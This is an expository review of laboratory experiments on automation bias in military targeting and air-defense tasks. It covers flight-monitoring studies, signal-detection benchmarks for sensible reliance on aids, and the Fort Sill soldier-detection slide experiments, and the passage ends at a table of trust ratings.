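# Laboratory experiments on automation bias in military targeting and air-defense tasks

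## Operators, decision aids and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists began studying it in airliner cockpits in the early 1990s. Researchers later applied the idea to weapons, where the output may be a box around a vehicle in a drone image, a symbol that labels a radar track hostile, or a light on a rifle that marks a figure as a friend.

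In nearly all the laboratory experiments on military targeting and air defense, an operator has a few seconds to find, classify or engage a target, with help from a computer aid that is usually right. The operator can also check other evidence, such as the raw image, the aircraft's speed and altitude, or the view through the sight, but this takes time that the operator may want for something else. The experimenter knows the truth about every target and decides in advance where the aid will fail, and so can count the errors that follow.

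Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to notice or act on something because the aid did not flag it. For example, recognition software may leave a missile launcher unmarked in an aerial photograph, and an analyst who would have found it unaided moves on. A *commission error* is acting on an aid's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites an example involving the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system had classified them as threats.

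In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that people show automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to them, as when a pilot follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments. They also exclude people who had no reasonable chance to check. They discuss Lavender, software the Israeli military used to draw up lists of possible targets in Gaza, whose output analysts reportedly approved within seconds at times. If the analysts had no time to verify a name, Jovchevski and his co-authors would blame the way the military used the system, not a bias in the analysts. This definition poses a problem for experiments that deliberately shorten the time to decide, because it doesn't specify how much time people must have for their errors to count as bias.

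### Misuse, disuse and levels of automation

People can also err by ignoring a good aid. *Dependence* here means acting on an aid's output, whatever that output is, and it can be too high or too low. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures *misuse*, depending on an aid when one should not, and *disuse*, ignoring it when one should depend on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) includes a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

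*Reliability* is the share of cases in which the aid is correct, but it doesn't show how many of the aid's alerts are false. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the target event is. Suppose that one contact in a hundred is hostile, and that an aid correctly classifies 95% of hostile contacts and 95% of harmless ones, which makes its reliability 95%. Out of a thousand contacts, it will flag nine or ten of the ten hostile ones and about fifty of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly five alerts in six are false. Whether an operator who learns to ignore those alerts is showing disuse or good judgment depends on how serious it would be to miss a hostile contact.

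Aids also differ in how much they leave to the person. *Information automation* gathers, filters or displays data and leaves the choice to the operator, while *decision automation* ranks options or recommends one. Researchers usually describe these differences with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person, always at level 7, on request at level 8 and when its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The decision aids in targeting experiments lie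 mostly between levels 2 and 6.

An aid's position on the scale seems to affect bias. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, report that bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the operator's own analysis. It is unclear how well such a scale predicts behavior outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human interaction with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators in complex systems do, and that research should move away from "constrained artificial situations".

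### The flight-monitoring experiments

The first evidence came from pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. The experiment that established the terminology used students and a much simpler task. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked whether people with an aid miss things they would have caught without it, or whether people doing a dull monitoring task miss things anyway. Skitka describes the full design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

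Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

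| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce: missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 wrong directives: followed | 3.92 (65%) | no aid to follow |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students, who had grown used to announcements, made omission errors on 41% of the six events, compared with 3% for the unaided students, who faced the same events on the same display. (Skitka's discussion lists the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) The 3% looks a little better than it is because any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event.

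The commission error rate is more startling and harder to interpret. Students who had been told that the gauges were never wrong still followed the aid 65% of the time when it contradicted the gauges. Nearly a quarter did so on all six occasions, and one student never did. This rate has no control group for comparison, because people working without an aid have no wrong directive to follow. It also measures needless button presses by students earning course credit, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a rate of missiles fired.

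Over the whole session in the 1999 paper's experiment, students with an aid did better than those without one by five events in a hundred. They gained about eleven on the ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid failed. The abstract's statement that participants without an aid outperformed those with one is true only of the unannounced events. The aided students' total of 88.67 is almost exactly the aid's own reliability of 88%, so on average they added almost nothing to what the aid would have scored by itself, although they had perfect instruments in front of them. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is. Every event counted the same in this task, whereas in air defense a single wrong engagement can outweigh a great many correct ones.

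When asked, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated its directives by about as much. Students who gave higher estimates of the share of wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 with omission and −0.44 with commission). Skitka summarizes this result backwards, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. The correlations prove little, since a student who checks the gauges will both catch more bad directives and remember more of them.

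A second experiment in the same NASA report tested remedies on 144 students, with half of the crews being single pilots and half pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" on every directive reduced either kind of error, and telling students that they *must* check the aid did not reliably help. Explaining omission and commission errors before the flight, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six (43%), from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. This difference may arise because a directive gives the operator an occasion to look at the gauge and a missing announcement does not, although the "Verify" prompt gave the same occasion every time and had no effect.

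### Where attention goes

Skitka and her colleagues explained that people save mental effort by using the aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey connected this idea to older research on *complacency*, which means checking an automated process less often than one should. Experimenters had found complacency mainly when people had to do other tasks by hand at the same time, and much less when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from how people direct their attention.

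In rough outline, their account is that traits of the operator and the system, above all the system's record of working well, incline the operator to check the raw data less often and attend to other tasks. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and each uneventful hour reinforces the habit. The harm appears only when the aid fails. If it fails to flag something, the operator is not looking at the evidence and makes an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, the operator may act without checking the data, or may look at a contrary reading without taking it in, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. A failure that the operator notices lowers trust and restores attention for a while.

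This account explains why people can say that an aid is fallible and still behave as if it were not, because what they believe about the aid need not determine where they look. It also suggests that there would be more trouble in a busy command post than at a quiet desk. Yet Skitka's own data fit it imperfectly. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the aided students should have tracked the target better, but they did not do so significantly. They also rated the task as just as hard and reported just as much effort as the unaided students. Perhaps the messages took up the attention freed from the gauges, but the experiment did not measure where anyone looked.

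Divided attention cannot be the whole cause. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as reading a scan for signs of cancer or interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's help. They therefore distinguish two forms of automation bias, which a count of commission errors lumps together because both can end in the same button press or trigger pull. In *weak* automation bias, the operator follows the aid without consulting the contrary evidence. In *strong* automation bias, the operator knows of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. Attention explains the weak form well. The strong form looks more like deference, a judgment that the machine is probably more accurate than the operator. A display that draws the eye to the right gauge would do little to prevent it.

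### Why armed forces paid for the research

Armed forces had practical reasons to care about both misuse and disuse. They were buying sensors that produced more images and tracks than people could examine, and aids to sort them, while keeping a person in charge of the decision to fire. That person is a safeguard only if he or she sometimes disagrees with the aid and is right. Disuse also worried them, because an identification device can't prevent friendly fire if soldiers ignore it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) addressed misuse and disuse together in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, where one of them worked. The Office of Naval Research sponsored a conference on people and automation, and Scerbo wrote the conference report, *Third International Conference on Automation Technology and Human Performance*.

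The military experiments differ mainly in how much of the job they reproduce. In the simplest, participants look briefly at slides of terrain and say whether a camouflaged soldier is there, with an aid's answer to help them. Rifle simulators add a weapon and a device that distinguishes friendly from unknown targets. In robot and drone simulators, one person steers, watches and communicates with help from an aid that cues targets but gives false alerts or misses some targets. Missile-retargeting and air-defense simulations put the operator in a command post, where the aid ranks options or labels aircraft, and some experiments also reduce the time available. More recent studies give imagery analysts the output of machine-learning software, or present a written targeting scenario to members of the public and to cadets. Most participants have been students or other civilians, and only a few experiments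 have used serving operators.

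## How to tell bias from sensible dependence

To measure automation bias, a researcher has to work out how much weight an aid's output deserves. Counting how often people follow wrong advice isn't enough, because no one can always tell good advice from bad, and even an operator who depends on an aid sensibly will follow some bad advice.

### When the operator and the aid disagree

Suppose that an operator has to call each contact hostile or friendly. Working alone, the operator is right 70% of the time. The aid is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the operator's. Out of 100 contacts, the results would be:

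| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 56 | 14 |
| Operator wrong | 24 | 6 |

The operator and the aid disagree about 38 of the 100 contacts, and the aid is right about 24 of those, or 63%. An operator who knows nothing more about a particular contact should therefore defer to the aid every time, and will get 80 contacts right instead of 70. This operator will also follow all 20 of the aid's wrong answers, so the commission error rate will be 100% even though the operator isn't biased.

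The conclusion holds even if the errors aren't independent. If the operator and the aid tend to fail on the same contacts, they disagree less often, but the aid is right in a larger share of the disagreements. Evidence about the individual contact does change the conclusion. Suppose the operator's 70% is an average of 90% on clear views and 50% on obscured ones, in equal numbers, while the aid scores 80% on both. The operator is then right in 69% of the disagreements about clear views. The operator should therefore overrule the aid on clear views and defer to it on obscured ones, which would get 85% of the contacts right.

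Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this kind of comparison to measure reliance, looking only at cases where the person and the aid disagree. Reliance, which is what dependence means here, is how often the person sides with the aid in those cases. They compare it with how often a perfectly rational person would do so, given the same information. They then separate the losses caused by siding with the aid too often or too rarely from those caused by siding with it on the wrong occasions. In the example with clear and obscured views, the ideal operator sides with the aid in 66% of disagreements. An operator who did so equally often, but at random, would get only about 77 contacts right, fewer than the aid by itself.

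Under the usual, simpler definition, *over-reliance* is accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Guo and colleagues show that this definition leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice and conclude that people rely on the aid too much.

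### Hits, false alarms and the best criterion

Signal detection theory offers a more exact way to set the standard. It assumes that every contact gives the operator some amount of evidence, that targets give more on average than non-targets, and that the two ranges overlap. The operator sets a cut-off, the *criterion*, and answers "target" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A "target" answer is a *hit* if a target is there and a *false alarm* if not. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, researchers calculate two numbers:

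d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the operator tells targets from non-targets, with 0 meaning guesswork. The criterion, c, measures *response bias*. It is 0 for a neutral operator, negative for one who says "target" readily and positive for one who is reluctant to. An operator with 77% hits and 23% false alarms has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0. A good operator should say "target" more readily when there is reason to expect one, so response bias is not in itself a fault.

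An aid's alert is such a reason. Suppose that the aid flags 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets. An alert is then four times as likely from a target, so it multiplies the odds of a target by 4, and silence divides them by 4. The operator's own evidence also multiplies the odds. If x is the amount of evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two overlapping curves, the ratio of their heights at x is e^(d′x). Putting these together:

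odds of a target = prior odds × cue × e^(d′x)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the operator should answer "target" whenever these odds exceed 1. The best criterion is the value of x at which they equal 1:

best c = −(ln prior odds + ln cue) / d′

The cue's likelihood ratio is 4 after an alert and ¼ after silence. If the prior odds are even and the operator's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5, the operator's decision criterion should move by ln 4 / 1.5, or about 0.92, down after an alert and up after silence. The shift should be smaller if the operator's own evidence is better. In the flight-monitoring experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, the gauges were always right, so the best shift was practically zero. Students who followed a directive that contradicted the gauges therefore gave the directive too much weight.

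With weaker evidence, even the ideal operator often errs when the aid is wrong. After a shift of 0.92, this operator says "target" for 57% of the non-targets that the aid wrongly flags, compared with 23% when working alone, and misses 57% of the targets that the aid fails to flag. Over all contacts, the operator is right 85% of the time with the aid, compared with 77% for the operator alone and 80% for the aid alone. A researcher who looked only at the aid's failures would see the error rate more than double, even though the operator was using the aid as well as possible.

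The calculation assumes that the aid's evidence is separate from the operator's. That is reasonable if the aid reads a transponder signal and the operator looks at the aircraft. But if recognition software and an analyst study the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistake. The alert then adds less information, and the best shift is usually smaller.

### Scoring the shifts people make

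Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured these shifts in 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students sorted intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with one of two aids. Half of the products were faulty. The better aid was right 90% of the time and the worse one 70%. Some students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Their unaided d′ averaged 1.79, from which the formula gives the best shift for each aid.

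| | Best shift | After an alert: with feedback / without | After silence: with feedback / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 1.23 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Worse aid | 0.47 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 |

Students with the better aid came close to the best shift if they had feedback. Without feedback they moved only about half to two-thirds of the way, which is disuse. The results with the worse aid are more puzzling. The shifts were about the right size, except that students without feedback shifted too little when the aid was silent, yet d′ fell to 1.6, below what the students had achieved alone. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse and say that the students should have ignored the aid. That seems too strong, because ideal use of even this aid would have raised d′ to about 2.0 if its errors were independent of theirs.

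The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment may never have moved a criterion at all. Bartlett and McCarley warn in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) that any habit of agreeing with an aid will show up as a shift in c. If the operator with a d′ of 1.5 settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, his or her c after alerts would be −0.75, not far from the ideal −0.92. But d′ among the flagged contacts would drop to 0.92, because tossing a coin discards good evidence along with bad. A researcher therefore has to check sensitivity as well as response bias. Tiredness could also have contributed to Wiczorek and Meyer's result, since every student used the aid last.

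Participants undershot by a wide margin in Bartlett and McCarley's own three experiments. They judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their criteria differed by about 1.3 between the aid's two possible answers, roughly half of what the ideal model predicted. The aid improved their sensitivity, but in the first two experiments they would have done better still by using only the better judge's answers, usually the aid's.

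People seem to use an aid least efficiently when it could help them most. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, efficiency was lowest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People's use of poor aids can look nearly ideal because, as *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, points out, the best strategy is to ignore a nearly worthless aid. The reluctance to rely on good aids may have little to do with machines, since *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* discusses the same failure to shift decision criteria far enough in memory tests.

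These results are the opposite of those from the flight-monitoring experiments, perhaps because someone judging dots has one image to look at and no other task. The formula gives the right weight only for evidence the operator has taken in, so it does not apply to an operator who isn't looking at the evidence.

### Base rates and the cost of errors

The best criterion also depends on how common targets are, because most alerts can be false when targets are rare. If half of all contacts are hostile, an alert from the aid with 80% hits and 20% false alarms is right 80% of the time. If 5% are hostile, then in a thousand contacts the aid flags 40 of the 50 hostile ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 40 of its 230 alerts, about 17%, are right.

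When only 5% of contacts are hostile, an alert should still move the criterion by 0.92, but from a higher starting point. With a d′ of 1.5, the ideal criterion is 1.96 without an aid and 1.04 after an alert, so the operator should still be reluctant to say "hostile" after an alert. This operator would follow only 4% of the aid's false alerts, compared with 57% when half the contacts are hostile. Commission error rates from experiments with different base rates are therefore not comparable, even if the aids are identical. Participants in an experiment where half the contacts are hostile also have good reason to follow alerts that a real crew, seeing mostly friendly and civilian aircraft, should doubt.

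All of this assumes that missing a hostile aircraft and engaging a friendly one are equally bad. If missing a hostile aircraft were 19 times as bad, that would exactly offset the 5% base rate, and the operator should act as if the odds were even. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked out the general case for the US military's air and missile defense organization. His method ranks every combination of sensor readings by how much more likely it is to come from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one, then uses the share of hostile aircraft and the severity of each error to set the threshold for declaring an aircraft hostile.

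Ralston's method treats even a missing reply as evidence. In his invented figures, 40% of friendly aircraft and 90% of hostile ones fail to give a valid answer to an electronic identification query. A missing reply then raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile to 69% if it was 50% before the query, but to only 11% if it was 5%. Combat identification aids for soldiers pose the same problem, because they answer "friend" or "unknown" and soldiers should give the two answers different weights. *Explain To Decide* (2023) uses this case to warn against measuring dependence without a benchmark, and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used response bias to study dependence on these aids in rifle simulators.

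### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when the aid raises an alert. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense, means assuming that nothing is there when the aid raises no alert. Joachim Meyer separated the two partly because of an experiment reported in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), in which he gave students a warning light for a task like controlling a production process. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Meyer took this as a sign that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions.

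He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which analyzes both how people respond to warning systems and how they should. Alerts and silences are separate pieces of evidence, and one can be right much more often than the other. When 5% of contacts are hostile, the alerts of the aid with 80% hits and 20% false alarms are right 17% of the time, but its silences are right 99% of the time. An operator who doubts the alerts and accepts the silences is using the aid sensibly, but a single score for dependence would not show this. Experiments in robot and drone simulators have since tested whether false alerts reduce only compliance and whether misses reduce only reliance.

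Some researchers swap these two definitions, as Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton do in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014). Their experiment also illustrates that responding to an alert may mean only taking a look. Sixty students steered a simulated drill while an aid chimed when a cart in a hidden window might be full. The researchers built four versions of the aid with almost the same d′, ranging from 91% hits and 15% false alarms to 67% hits and 3% false alarms. Students checked the cart after about 97% of chimes, regardless of version. Checking carried no explicit penalty, so this was hardly bias, though firing at whatever the aid flagged could be.

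### What each measure can show

Researchers have used five main measures of dependence, and each leaves something open.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the aid's | Operators who ignore the aid also agree with it often |
| Switching | Changes of answer after the operator sees the aid's | The operator has to commit to an answer first |
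| Response bias | Movement of c after an alert or silence | Different strategies can produce the same movement |
| Verification | Raw data that the operator opens before acting | Opening the data is not the same as taking it in |
| Trust ratings | Answers to a questionnaire | Ratings may not match behavior |

Agreement is the easiest measure to misread. In the example of a 70% operator and an 80% aid, an operator who never looked at the aid would agree with it on 62 contacts in 100, including 6 of the 20 contacts the aid got wrong. Measuring switching instead removes these coincidences and provides the separate human judgment that Guo and colleagues' method requires. But it makes everyone study the evidence before seeing the advice, which prevents the weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence.

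In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students managed faults in a simulated life-support system. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. After a long run of correct diagnoses, an automated aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Someone with only the click log would not have judged these eleven complacent, and could not have told whether they overlooked the contradiction or noticed it and deferred to the aid.

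*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviews many ways to measure trust. Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they predict behavior only loosely. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust after training correlated modestly with reliance (0.31) and not significantly with compliance. Feedback increased both reliance and compliance without changing the trust ratings.

With any of these measures, a researcher needs to know what people would have done without the aid. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* defines compliance with a warning system as being more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it. Manzey and colleagues gave 14 students without an aid the fault that the study's aid misdiagnosed, and 13 identified it correctly. Without that group, a reader could suppose that the fault was hard to identify. Some researchers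 instead test the same people with and without the aid. This removes differences between groups but introduces effects of practice and fatigue unless the order varies, as it did in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

Comparison with an unaided group shows how much the aid changed people's answers, but not whether they relied on it too much. Over-reliance is easy to identify in Manzey's experiment because nearly everyone could find the fault from the readings alone, so a contrary diagnosis from the aid deserved little weight. If the unaided group had been judging blurred images and getting a quarter of them wrong, a similar rise in errors when the aid failed could have resulted from sensible dependence. A researcher would have to compare those added errors with the improvement on images that the aid got right.

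## Soldier-detection slides and trust after an aid's errors

The simplest experiments on military targets use images that nobody can judge perfectly. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, ran a series of them with Hall Beck of Appalachian State University and Linda Pierce of the US Army Research Laboratory. They showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post near Cameron, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier.

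### The Fort Sill task

Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, reported an experiment in which 91 students each viewed 226 slides. For students with an aid, each trial had four steps:

1. A slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second. About half of the slides showed one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden.
2. The aid's verdict appeared, either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.
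3. The student decided whether the soldier had been there, with no time limit.
4. The student rated how certain the decision was on a five-point scale.

The experimenters described the aid as a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a person. They told the students that misses and false alarms were equally serious. Some students worked without an aid, and the others knew that theirs was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

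Students saw the contrast detector's verdict only after the slide had disappeared, so they could check it only against their memory of a brief look, whereas students in the flight-monitoring experiments could always check the gauges. The task also only loosely resembles using the equipment Dzindolet had in mind, two devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and identify it as a friend if the signal comes back. The contrast detector indicated whether a soldier was present but not which side he was on.

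Dzindolet measured misuse as the probability of an error when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of an error when the aid was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13. Misuse was higher regardless of the aid's reliability, and Dzindolet concluded that it was the more common problem.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because even an ideal user errs more often when the aid is wrong than when it is right. If a student working alone gets 80% of the slides right, and the aid's errors are independent of the student's, the formula for the best criterion gives an ideal user of the 60% aid error rates of 27% on slides the aid got wrong and 14% on slides it got right. These are almost exactly the rates Dzindolet found. For the 90% aid, the ideal user's rates would be 68% and 2%. By this standard, the students gave the poor aid about the right weight and the good aid far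 too little. The comparison is rough, because the 80% is assumed and the researchers took their error rates from a signal-detection curve instead of counting wrong answers.

The two probabilities also apply to very different numbers of slides. If the rates were the same for all three aids, the errors in 100 slides would be:

| Aid's reliability | Student's errors when the aid was wrong | Student's errors when the aid was right | All the student's errors | Aid's own errors |
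|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |

With the best aid, about four-fifths of the errors would involve a student rejecting correct advice, and a student would do better by copying all of the aid's answers. Most errors would involve following wrong advice only with the worst aid.

More worryingly, the aid's reliability seems to have made little difference. In the Army report that sets out their framework, Dzindolet and colleagues note that students did not depend more on the better aids, even though they knew the reliability figures. They suggest that reliability might have mattered if students had received feedback throughout instead of a figure near the start. They compare the result with a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which people monitored an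 automated system too little whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. When its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes, people monitored it properly. People may notice a change in an aid's performance more readily than they take account of a constant level. Other experiments did find that people depended more on more reliable systems, so reliability's lack of effect here is not a general rule.

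### When the aid answers last

In experiments from 1999, the same group reversed the order. Students saw each slide, answered, rated their confidence, and then saw the contrast detector's result. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own decisions.

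Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck reported a similar result in a 1999 conference poster. Although the students knew that the aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, 67% chose to ignore its decisions.

Dzindolet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of the advice. A student who sees the verdict before deciding can use it as a shortcut, judging a doubtful shape to be a soldier because the screen shows "present". This shortcut is unavailable once the student has decided, which leaves only a preference for relying on oneself. On this account, the tendency toward misuse outweighs that preference when the advice comes first.

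People who answer first can also compare the aid's performance with their own. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment with 40 trials. In each one, people tried to recognize an image, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. Trust fell more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded. It fell slightly more after a failure if the person's first answer had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant, and it rose more after a success if the first answer had been wrong. People who see the advice first may never know what they would have answered alone, so they can't resent the aid for leading them away from a correct answer.

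The slide experiments differed in what they measured as well as in order. The 2001 experiment measured errors on individual slides, while the 1999 experiments measured a single choice about whose decisions would earn the reward. In 1999, students had already given their answers when they saw the aid's verdicts, so a wrong verdict could not have misled them. A student could let the aid's verdict influence every slide and still refuse to stake a reward on it. Dzindolet and her co-authors call their evidence for the effect of order indirect. A direct test would keep the slides and the measure the same and change only the order.

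The students' written reasons suggest that they chose partly on grounds other than accuracy. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among those with an automated aid, 17% said they felt they ought to earn their own reward, compared with 44% of those who had another person's decisions as their aid. Rejecting the aid also cost students little. If a student had made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid 20, the student would expect to lose only 50 cents in coupons by rejecting it.

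Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce reported in 2000 that disuse fell in a later experiment when students received feedback on the aid's better performance after each slide, at the end of the session, or both.

Dzindolet and colleagues expected disuse to be a greater problem than misuse in combat. They reasoned that soldiers are strongly motivated to make an effort themselves, and cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. They suggested that misuse might not exist among people so highly motivated. In the same report, they predicted that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in the student experiments, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. None of the experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether higher stakes increase or reduce disuse.

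### Explaining why the aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, followed trust over time in three further studies with Cameron University students and the Fort Sill slides. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. Students who received this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

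That last result makes it doubtful that the explanation improved the students' judgment. A useful explanation would help people recognize which verdicts to doubt. For example, a routine that looks for contrasts might mistake a shadow for a soldier and miss a soldier whose uniform matched the bushes behind him. A student who understood this could discount "present" after glimpsing a dark patch under a tree, and "absent" after glimpsing thick scrub. Dependence on the aid would then rise on some slides and fall on others. Instead, the researchers report a general rise, which also occurred when dependence was unwarranted.

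Relying more on an aid prevents more errors than it causes if the aid is good and people are neglecting it, but it does more harm than good if the aid is poor. The explanation seems to have made it easier for students to excuse the aid's errors but not to predict them, though they had little chance to do so when they saw each slide for less than a second. Training of this kind could make soldiers more willing to use a bad aid as well as a good one. A more direct remedy is to tell them how reliable the aid is, which researchers have tried in rifle simulators.

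### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed that trust begins high and falls so sharply because people expect a machine to perform almost perfectly, an expectation they called the *perfect automation schema*. In their account, an aid's error stands out and stays in memory, so people underestimate the aid's reliability and stop using it. People expect other people to make mistakes, so a human helper's error reduces trust less.

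In the 1999 experiments, the experimenters told some students before the task that they would receive the contrast detector's decisions, and others that they would receive the previous participant's. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect. Students expected the contrast detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides, and the previous participant about 46.

Later research supports the idea that conspicuous errors damage trust most. An aid that misses a soldier standing in the open looks incompetent, even if it detects hidden soldiers better than any human. *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* describes two target-detection experiments, and its title states their main finding. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, the errors were either misses or false alarms, and they occurred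 either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones.

Early errors also seem to matter more than later ones. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents make mistakes, discusses a *first failure effect*, in which a system's first failure has a lasting influence on how people deal with it. In a fault-management experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

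None of this shows that people judge machines and humans by different standards. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested that claim in three experiments with about 820 participants. The tasks were deciding on loans, estimating the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, and judging the reactivity of containers in a simulated chemical plant. Participants received recommendations that supposedly came from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision-support system or a human expert. Half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest saw only correct ones.

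| Task | Trust in human expert | Trust in AI | Trust in decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray scans | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

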